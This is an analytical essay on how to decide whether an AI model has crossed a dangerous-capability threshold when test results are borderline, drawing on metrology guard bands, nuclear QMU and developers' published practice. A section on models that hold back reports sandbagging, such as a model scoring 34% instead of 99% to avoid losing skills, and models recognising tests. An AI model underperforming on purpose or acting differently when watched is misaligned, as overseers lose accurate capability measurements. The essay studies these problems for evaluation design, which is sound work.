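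Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to test a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is in between. If a missed case were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a perfect test were a fifth as bad as a false alarm, the range for testing would run from about 1% to 80%.

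The 5% figure assumes that the cost of each type of error is fixed. If both costs grow with distance from the threshold, and each point above it costs 19 times as much as each point below it, the expected losses balance at z = 1.14, where the chance of a crossing is about 13%. Evaluators can then tolerate a higher chance of a missed crossing because most missed crossings will be small.

### Which shape fits AI thresholds

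For many AI thresholds, the danger probably grows smoothly. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an AI system's danger as a single continuous quantity, while noting that decision-makers may tie policies to a set level of it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which involves doubling the rate of progress, is a point on such a scale. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, and doubling the rate makes that 81-fold. At 1.9 times the normal rate, the improvement would be about 65-fold, and it is hard to see why danger should begin between 65 and 81. Attackers also differ in skill, so a slightly better model may put an attack within reach of only a few more people.

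But some harms may rise steeply. An attack can require every one of its steps to succeed. If it has ten independent steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 90% to 95%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 35% to 60%. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons describes a model that can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier, and removing the last barrier could change the risk abruptly. Whether a steep rise counts as a jump depends on u. If harm climbs from low to high within 2 points and u is 8 points, the jump formula is close enough. If the climb takes 40 points, the proportional formula fits better.

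Policy consequences jump at a threshold, so a model barely past it triggers the same duties as one far beyond it. Under the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model with lighter protections if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but a model past one of them needed stronger safeguards. Under the current version, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold is "highly capable", and Anthropic must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would have to delay development as needed until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk.

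Not all of these jumps are large. GovAI notes that when a model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices. A false alarm there therefore leads to little more than extra reporting. Regulators may also forgive a narrow miss more readily than a wide one, which would make the legal consequences less abrupt.

The most realistic loss function seems to combine the two shapes, with a fixed loss A for being on the wrong side of the threshold plus c for every point of distance from it. If both errors carry the same loss, the expected loss at the threshold is A/2 + 0.4cu. A larger test shrinks only the second term. Very high precision near the threshold would therefore mostly help the developer comply with its policy, and would prevent little additional harm. Compliance still matters, because outsiders rely on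 the developer to do what it promised. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds, with less demanding mitigations, before the one for automated research. Replacing one large step with several small ones would make A smaller at each threshold.

### When nobody can state the size of the loss

Developers seldom give a usable figure for these losses. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds, and scored the company 20% on defining its risk tolerance. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk only in words, with examples such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

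Evaluators can often reach a verdict anyway. If the two costs are fixed, the break-even probability depends only on their ratio, and a rough range for that ratio may be enough. If a missed crossing is between 10 and 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the break-even probability is between 1% and 9%. The probability of a crossing is below this whole range for the model that solved 12 tasks and above it for the one that solved 18. A developer that has only a tolerated error rate can calculate the cost ratio that rate implies. Tolerating a 1% chance of a missed crossing implies a ratio of 99, so the developer should ask whether it would accept 99 false alarms to prevent one missed crossing.

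Even a poor guess at the ratio does limited damage. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) examines payments for correct answers in perception experiments and finds that fairly large shifts in a cut-off hardly change the expected payoff, a pattern it calls a flat maximum. If estimates fall evenly on both sides of the threshold, evaluators who assume a ratio of 10 when the true one is 19 raise their average loss by only about 6%. So the opening objection is right about the exact position of the cut-off. But close to the break-even point both choices can have a large expected loss, and only better information reduces it.

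The ratio does not determine how much evaluators should spend on a test. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), recommends balancing the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing the true value better, which requires some idea of the size of the loss. For cases without a credible prior, Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, propose making a trial large enough that the expected outcome of the decision is within a small amount, ε, of the best choice, whatever the truth is. If two treatments differ by no more than ε, either is good enough. They suggest setting ε at the smallest difference that matters in clinical practice, which one study of an ointment put at 5 percentage points in the infection rate.

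An AI developer could likewise decide how many points past the threshold make no practical difference, which is easier than putting a number on the harm from a catastrophe. If it fears missed crossings more than false alarms, it would have to give them extra weight. The method also works only if the loss shrinks near the threshold. If harm jumps at the threshold and evaluators clear every model that scores below it, a model barely past the threshold has an expected loss of about C/2, however many tasks they run. They can reduce that loss only by moving the cut-off below the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

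## Decision rules for borderline results

Measurement laboratories routinely move the cut-off away from the limit in this way. A laboratory that checks products against a legal limit follows a decision rule that states in advance how to account for uncertainty in the result. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012 and OIML reissued. It sets one limit for the true value and, where necessary, a different one for the measured value.

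### Separate limits for the true and the measured value

The tolerance limit is the highest or lowest true value that a requirement permits. The acceptance limit is the highest or lowest measured value at which the laboratory will accept an item. The guard band is the interval between these two limits. The conformance probability is the probability that the item meets the requirement, given the measurement. For a single tolerance limit, under the same assumptions as before, this probability is Φ(z).

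The guide names the two possible errors after the people they usually harm. Consumer's risk is the probability of accepting an item that fails the requirement, since a buyer will then rely on it. Producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good item, which the producer then cannot sell. A threshold for a dangerous capability works like an upper tolerance limit. Consumer's risk is then the probability of failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, with the public as the consumer, and producer's risk is the probability of a false alarm, with the developer as the producer.

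OIML also distinguishes the risk for one item from the risk for a series. The specific consumer's risk is the chance that a particular accepted item fails the requirement, and it depends on that item's result. The global consumer's risk is the chance that an item picked at random will both fail the requirement and pass the test, so it also depends on how many items lie near the limit. Suppose a developer tests many models on 40 tasks each and clears every model that scores below 50%. If the true success rates are spread around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, fewer than 1 model in 30,000 will be a missed crossing, but if they are spread around 50% with the same standard deviation, about 16% will be. A developer whose models improve every few months therefore can't rely on a long record of correct verdicts, because that record comes from models that were far from the threshold.

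### Simple and guarded acceptance

Under simple acceptance, the laboratory accepts any item whose measured value is within the tolerance limit, however uncertain the measurement. An item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of failing the requirement. The rule is also called "shared risk" because the producer and user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions.

In practice, laboratories combine simple acceptance with a ceiling on the uncertainty. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, considers a conformity decision worthless if nobody has taken uncertainty into account at any stage (*Decision rules and statements of conformity*, 2024). In one example from its guidance, a vehicle with a maximum weight of 2,200 kg passes if its measured weight is below that limit and the expanded uncertainty, about 2u, is at most 100 kg. Otherwise it fails.

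A fixed ceiling like this is easy to administer, but it doesn't account for how far the result is from the limit. A vehicle measured at 2,199 kg with an expanded uncertainty of 100 kg passes, although the chance that it is overweight is about 49%. One measured at 1,500 kg with an expanded uncertainty of 150 kg fails, although it is more than nine standard uncertainties below the limit.

Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, usually by a multiple of u. This gap, called the guard band, is commonly 2u. With normal errors, an item measured at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of failing the requirement, and items further inside have a smaller chance. UKAS gives 2.5% because it uses the exact 95% interval, 1.96u on each side. By the break-even calculation for fixed losses, a 2u band suits a decision in which a missed crossing is about 43 times as bad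 as a false alarm.

In one of OIML's examples, a metal drinks container must withstand at least 490 kPa. Its measured burst pressure is 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. The margin is 19.7 kPa, so z is 2.3 and the conformance probability is 99%. A guard band of 2u is 17.2 kPa wide and puts the acceptance limit at 507.2 kPa, so the container passes. If the measured pressure had been 500 kPa, the container would have had a 12% chance of being too weak. It would have passed under simple acceptance but failed under the guarded rule.

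The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Police need to be confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. For a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, OIML calculates that they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% confident that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h was very probably speeding but gets no ticket. This rule, called guarded rejection, gives the benefit of the doubt to the person being measured. Statistics cannot determine who should get that benefit, and the guide calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision.

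### Three zones for a success rate

Guard bands on both sides of a threshold divide the possible results into three zones. In the hacking test with 40 tasks and a threshold of 50%, u is 7.9 points for a model at the threshold, so bands of 2u on each side cover scores from about 34% to 66%.

| Tasks solved out of 40 | Zone | Chance that the true rate is 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | Clearly below | 0.9% or less |
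| 14 to 26 | Borderline | 2.3% to 97.7% |
| 27 to 40 | Clearly above | 99.1% or more |

The chances are based on a flat prior and normally distributed errors. The model that solved 12 tasks is clearly below the threshold, and the one that solved 18 is borderline. Nearly a third of the possible scores on the 40-task test are borderline. A larger test shrinks the borderline zone, which runs from about 44% to 56% with 266 tasks. A model with a true rate of 40% would score clearly below the threshold in only about a fifth of 40-task tests, compared with about 90% of 266-task tests.

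Once the zones are defined, evaluators still need a rule for borderline models. They can treat such a model as having crossed the threshold, treat it as not having crossed, or test it again. UKAS gives an example of the last option for a product whose pressure must not exceed 120 kPa. If the expanded uncertainty is at most 2 kPa, the product passes at 120 kPa or less and fails above 130 kPa. In every other case the laboratory tests it again. This rule favours the producer, because a product measured just below 120 kPa passes at once, while one measured at 129 kPa is tested again.

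Retesting can defeat the purpose of a guard band if evaluators discard the earlier results. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% will solve 13 or fewer of 40 tasks in 1.9% of tests, and 27 or more in another 1.9%. If the evaluators drew 40 fresh tasks after each borderline result and stopped at the first result that wasn't borderline, they would eventually clear this model half the time. They should pool the results of all the tests and decide beforehand how many retests they will allow. They also need a default for a model that is still borderline after the last retest.

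### Margin divided by uncertainty

Nuclear-weapon laboratories in the United States express the same comparison as a single number. The country has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the laboratories have to judge from computer models, component tests and old test data whether each weapon would still work. In 2001 the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop a framework for this, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For each factor that is critical to a weapon's performance, they estimate the margin M, which is how far the factor is from the point of failure, and the uncertainty U in that margin. Then they calculate

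confidence ratio = M / U.

A ratio well above 1 supports confidence in the weapon, and a ratio near or below 1 means more work is needed. If U is 2u, the ratio is half the standardised margin z, and a ratio of 1 puts the result at the edge of a 2u guard band. The model that solved 12 of 40 tasks has a ratio of 1.4, and the one that solved 18 has a ratio of 0.3.

Users value the ratio because it has no units, so engineers can rank very different factors on one scale and work first on those with the lowest ratios. According to a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the laboratories intended to use their margins and uncertainties to target resources in this way. The report also described two outside technical reviews. Both strongly supported QMU but found it at an early stage and recommended that the government define its technical details further.

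How the uncertainty, U, is calculated can change the verdict. Suppose a margin is 12 units and has two independent uncertainties of 6 and 8 units. A cautious engineer might add them to get a U of 14, making the ratio of margin to U 0.86. A statistician would normally take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a U of 10 and a ratio of 1.2. Readers therefore need to know how U was calculated to interpret a reported ratio.

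The ratio also doesn't show the size of the margin. A margin of 20 points with an uncertainty of 10 gives a ratio of 2, and so does a margin of 2 points with an uncertainty of 1. An unnoticed systematic error of 3 points could put the second result on the wrong side of the threshold but not the first. AI evaluators who report a ratio should therefore also report the margin and the uncertainty. Even so, the ratio would be better than a bare score, which omits both the threshold and the uncertainty.

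### What AI developers do with borderline results

AI developers have faced borderline results since at least 2025, mostly in biology. Their decision rules resemble the laboratories' rules, but the developers seldom quantify the guard band.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third level of its safeguards at the time, which combined tighter security for the model with filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. One piece of evidence was a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model but concluded that it no longer could, so it defaulted to the stronger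 safeguards. This amounts to guarded acceptance with an unspecified guard band.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as "High" in biology, a level that a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and turned on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level, but earlier that year it had reported that several of its biology tests put its models on the cusp of it.

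Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have alert thresholds, set low enough that a model should reach them some time before it reaches a critical capability level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Based on the model's results, the company thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations, which is some of the preparation that reaching the critical level would require.

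An alert threshold is set below the decision threshold partly to allow for progress between tests, which would be necessary even if the tests were perfectly precise. The gap also protects against measurement error, but only if it is wide enough for the test. A gap of 10 points below a 50% threshold equals 2u for a test of 100 independent tasks. For a test of 40 tasks, it is less than 1.3u, and a model at the 50% threshold would fail to set off the alert in about one test in ten.

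### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

By contrast, Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests. Expert participants had 16 hours to work on a demanding scientific problem with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths.

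Some results suggest that the model is close to the threshold. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16 did. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Other results suggest that the model has not crossed the threshold. No report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

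Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably has not crossed CB-2, but asks what number would have led Anthropic to decide that it had. Without that number, nobody can calculate whether an increase from 8.4 to 15 days covered most of the distance to the threshold or very little of it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in capability.

The evidence for the previous model was also thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but notes that the verdict rested mostly on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check the verdict before release.

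The usual formulas for u do not apply to a panel's judgement. UKAS discusses a comparable problem, in which a human examiner classifies smells. In its example, the laboratory may report a classification only if the examiner has shown at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. AI developers could adapt this by giving graders some reports of known quality and publishing how often the graders rate them correctly. Nobody would expect 99.5% for something as complex as a research plan, but a published figure would give readers some idea of how wide the borderline zone is.

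The formal default for CB-2 seems to be that a model has not crossed the threshold until the evidence shows that it has. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong essay about the earlier Mythos 5, explains how this can happen without bad faith. No company can ethically test whether its model can develop and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish. Evaluators need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but they need only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. Evidence from partial tests will therefore tend to look suggestive but insufficient, however much of it there is.

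That default matters less than it might, because Anthropic doesn't wait for a CB-2 verdict before protecting its models. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. Anthropic took a similar approach in September with Claude Opus 5.5. According to that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats it as past CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and 5.1. So Anthropic applies at least some cautious safeguards despite the optimistic classification, but outsiders don't have a rule, fixed in advance, for which evidence would make it do more.

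### Who pays for an imprecise test

Critics of precautionary defaults can argue that they remove the incentive to measure well. A developer that has already applied the stronger safeguards learns from a better test only whether it needed them. If the safeguards cost little compared with the test, or if the developer would keep them anyway, it has little reason to run one. The public would then never find out how capable the model was, and the developer would be badly prepared for the next threshold.

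This objection is fair against a default that applies whatever the test result. It is much weaker against a guard band measured in multiples of u, because the band shrinks as the test becomes more precise. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, the threshold is 50%, and evaluators clear a model only if it scores at least 2u below the threshold.

| Tasks in the test | Highest score that clears a model | Chance of clearing a model at 30% |
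|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 40 | 34% | 70% |
| 100 | 40% | 99% |

A developer that runs only 10 tasks will probably have to pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need, but it can avoid that cost by running 100. The opposite default, which treats a model as having crossed only when its score is at least 2u above the threshold, gives developers a reason to test as little as possible. Under that rule, evaluators would miss a model with a true rate of 70% in 85% of 10-task tests but only 1% of 100-task tests.

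The precautionary default makes the developer bear the consequences of an imprecise test. The developer chooses the tasks, has full access to the model and can pay for more testing. This seems better than leaving the consequences to the public, who can do none of these things, provided that the safeguards are burdensome enough to make the developer care about the result.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 suggests that a precautionary pause can encourage further testing. The company kept testing the model after the pause, and the cost of the pause was a good reason to hurry. The optimistic default for CB-2 has no better record of encouraging testing. The LessWrong review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for that threshold since 28 May 2026.

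A developer can also make precautions less burdensome without measuring capability any better. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. The change shows that false alarms matter to the company, but it narrowed the safeguards without reducing uncertainty about the model's capabilities. Some of the burden of the broader blocks had fallen on researchers with legitimate questions, who, like the public, cannot improve Anthropic's tests.

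A guard band based on u also gives developers a reason to understate u. A developer that counts 400 closely related tasks as independent, or leaves out systematic error, gets a narrower band and passes more easily. OIML's procedures assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows of, and outside assessors check such things at accredited laboratories. An AI developer's u deserves the same scrutiny, especially when the result is just outside the band.

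For cases like CB-2, where nobody can calculate u, the essay on warning levels proposes that developers keep the existing thresholds and add intermediate levels below them. These levels would be tied to things developers can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often a human has to correct it. Developers would commit in advance to the result that triggers each protective measure. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger safeguards, and a developer that wanted to avoid them would have to explain why the evidence was misleading. The essay leaves experts to define the levels. If Anthropic had published such a level before testing Mythos 5.2, the estimate of 15 working days could have been compared with it.

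## Errors that more test runs do not reduce

A guard band of 2u protects only against the errors included in u. In the 40-task hacking test, u includes only random error. If a missing tool or some other systematic error lowers every score, a model that is past the threshold can still score far below the guard band.

### Adding a bound on bias

Bias is the size of a systematic error. Evaluators who knew the bias would correct for it. Usually they know at most how large it could plausibly be, and this limit is the bias bound, b. To clear a model, they need to bound only the errors that make it look weaker than it is. The true value can lie above the estimate by as much as b before random error adds anything, so the result is clear of the threshold only if

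margin > b + k·u,

where k is 1.64 for a tolerated 5% chance of error, as before.

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 independent hacking tasks instead of 40, and the model solves 3,000. The estimate is 30%, u is 0.46 points, and the margin of 20 points is about 44 times u. But the evaluators gave the model no debugger, and after reading a sample of transcripts they think up to a quarter of the tasks might have failed for that reason. So b is 25 points, and the margin would have to exceed 25 + 1.64 × 0.46, or 25.8 points, for the evaluators to reach a verdict.

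| Tasks | k·u | Margin needed if b is 5 | Margin needed if b is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 36.9 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 28.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 25.8 |

When a measured score is 20 points from the threshold, 40 tasks are enough to show which side the true score is on if the systematic error is at most 5 points. If the systematic error could be as large as 25 points, even 10,000 tasks are not enough, because the error could exceed the margin and running more tasks does not reduce it.

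A smaller b also means the test needs fewer tasks, because bias narrows the margin. A model exactly at the 50% threshold could score as low as 50% minus b, so the evaluators have to distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 50% minus b. With the earlier formula and a 5% risk of either error, this takes 63 tasks if b is zero, 110 if b is 5 points, 244 if it is 10 and 947 if it is 15, while no number of tasks is enough if it is 20.

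A bound on errors that lower scores only helps show that a model is below a threshold. To conclude that a model is above the threshold, evaluators need a separate bound on errors that inflate scores, such as leaked answers or a grader that the model can fool. The two bounds can differ a lot. Poor tools can make a model fail at tasks it is able to do, but they can't explain its successes. In a test without leaks, 35 successes in 40 tasks are therefore better evidence that a model is above 50% than 5 in 40 are that it is below.

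Measurement laboratories usually include their uncertainty about a systematic effect in u by adding squares. That suits an error equally likely to go in either direction. Weak elicitation causes error in only one direction, so adding b in full is safer. Adding it in full is also cautious when b has several sources, because it allows for all of them reaching their limits at once.

### Weak elicitation

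Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4 that show an elicitation gap. The model solved 72.5% of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified in an ordinary run. It solved 79.4% when Anthropic let it make several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke existing tests, and had a scoring model pick the best of the rest. One technique applied to one finished model produced this gap of 6.9 points. For 500 independent tasks, u is about 2 points, so the gap is more than three times the random error.

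A developer that ran only the ordinary version would need a b of at least 7 points on that benchmark, and probably more, because better tools or further training might have raised the score further. The gap may also be larger on dangerous tasks, because companies train their models to refuse them and a refusal counts as a failure unless the evaluators remove it.

How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on whose use of the model the threshold covers. If it covers use by a well-funded group that has stolen the model, the relevant measure is what that group could get the model to do with months of work. An evaluator with two weeks before a release has to allow for how much more the group could achieve.

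### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model can also fail on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models a multiplication test and documentation to read. One version of the documentation said that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had no reason to hold back and 34% when it did. A score can be at most 50 points below a 50% threshold, so this 65-point difference is larger than any possible margin below it. More runs don't reduce this error, because the model has the same reason to hold back in every run.

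Bias from deliberate underperformance is hard to express as a single b, because it is close to zero if the model performs at full ability and very large if it doesn't. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that the model is deliberately underperforming and subtract that from the tolerated chance of error. If evaluators tolerate a 5% chance of a missed crossing and estimate a 2% chance of deliberate underperformance, counting every such case as a missed crossing, 3% is left for random error and k rises from 1.64 to 1.88. If they estimate a chance of 5% or more, no score can clear the model, and they need other evidence that it performed at full ability.

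To hold back only in tests, a model must be able to recognise them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at it. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score, but a model that can do so may behave differently in real use, and its score would not reflect that difference.

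Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) describe a general version of this problem in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. If evaluators draw tasks at random from the situations in which people will use the model, the average score is a valid estimate regardless of how the model works internally. When there are several kinds of situation with no known connection, good performance in one does not guarantee good performance in the others, so evaluators have to sample each separately. For a model that can recognise tests, "test" and "real use" are two such situations, and evaluators can sample only the test situation before release.

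Sandbagging is also difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and had a second team try to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task did bring the sandbagging models to full performance, but such training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which side of a threshold the model is on, since the model has the ability either way.

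### Reference values that are themselves uncertain

Evaluators score a model against a reference, such as an answer key or the time that human experts need, and that reference can be wrong. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%. Because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, its random error is only roughly a quarter of a point, and even a perfect model would appear to be safely below a threshold of 95%.

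An AI model's time horizon depends on how long tasks take humans. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, these measurements were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's value instead. METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exact.

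*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in November 2026 without that assumption. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. Independent errors make some task times too long and others too short, so they mostly cancel over many tasks, but errors in the same direction don't. If every human time were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. This is a scenario, not an estimate of the actual error, but it is a reasonable starting point for b.

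Evaluators compare time horizons by ratio, so b and k·u become factors that multiply instead of adding. Suppose a model's estimated horizon is 2 hours, the threshold is 6 hours, and random error means the true horizon could plausibly be 1.6 times the estimate. The threshold is 3 times the estimate, so the model is clear of it when only random error is counted. With the systematic factor of 2.3 included, the threshold would have to be at least 2.3 × 1.6, or about 3.7, times the estimate for the model to be clear of it, so the result is borderline.

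Part of the error has a known direction. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise the 2-hour horizon in the example to between 2.6 and 2.9 hours. Evaluators should correct for this kind of error and use b only for the error that remains.

The human completion times used as reference values are least reliable for the long tasks needed to measure the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR has few long tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than those of short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The random error is therefore already large for long horizons, and the guessed times add systematic error to it.

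How much this matters depends on the threshold. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out when evaluators compare two models on the same tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such an error would therefore affect a threshold for the speed of progress much less than a threshold of 6 hours. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

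Even exact human times might not measure how difficult tasks are for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 3-minute horizon may need only a small improvement to reach a 30-minute threshold, even though the two look far apart in human time. The choice of curve can also introduce error. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons for 80% success are off by an order of magnitude, which would exceed most margins.

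### Measuring the wrong thing precisely

In the cases so far, evaluators measured the right quantity badly. They can also measure a proxy, which usually correlates with the capability of concern but isn't the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic had a public exchange about one such proxy in November and December 2026.

The proxy was perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment of text that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N positions is

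loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. Each position in the text counts as an observation, so with enough text the random error can be very small.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using these losses in shared safety standards. He suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified degree.

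Pretraining loss clearly reflects some real progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster, in a period of rapid advances. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, almost entirely through later stages of training.

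Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. The post includes these figures, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates them. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

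| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, and the other three are practically equal. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

The table allows a crude estimate of b in units of loss. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by 0.028 in loss and 10 points on the index. At that rate, the 22 points that o3 gained with almost no change in loss are worth about 0.06. Now suppose developers agreed on a limit of 0.70 and one of them measured a new model at 0.74, with an uncertainty of 0.001. The margin is 40 times u but smaller than b. With enough reinforcement learning, the model could be as capable as the limit was meant to prevent. (The rate comes from two models, and nobody knows whether it holds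 at lower losses.)

Pachocki's post lists the omission as one of four problems, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The dispute is over how much a limit can rely on loss. Kaplan expects that if developers cap pretraining alone, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. If so, the limit would increase b. That seems right to us, and it applies to any proxy that a developer has a reason to keep low.

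Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an estimate of how fast b might grow, based on 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) would not have shown up in a measure of perplexity. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially under a cap, when developers would work harder on everything else.

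Developers could also raise the loss without making a model weaker. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues, who use this example, think auditors would catch this obvious trick but might disagree about what counts as gaming in subtler cases. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of limits. We agree that such a limit could slow development, but a loss above it would be weak evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

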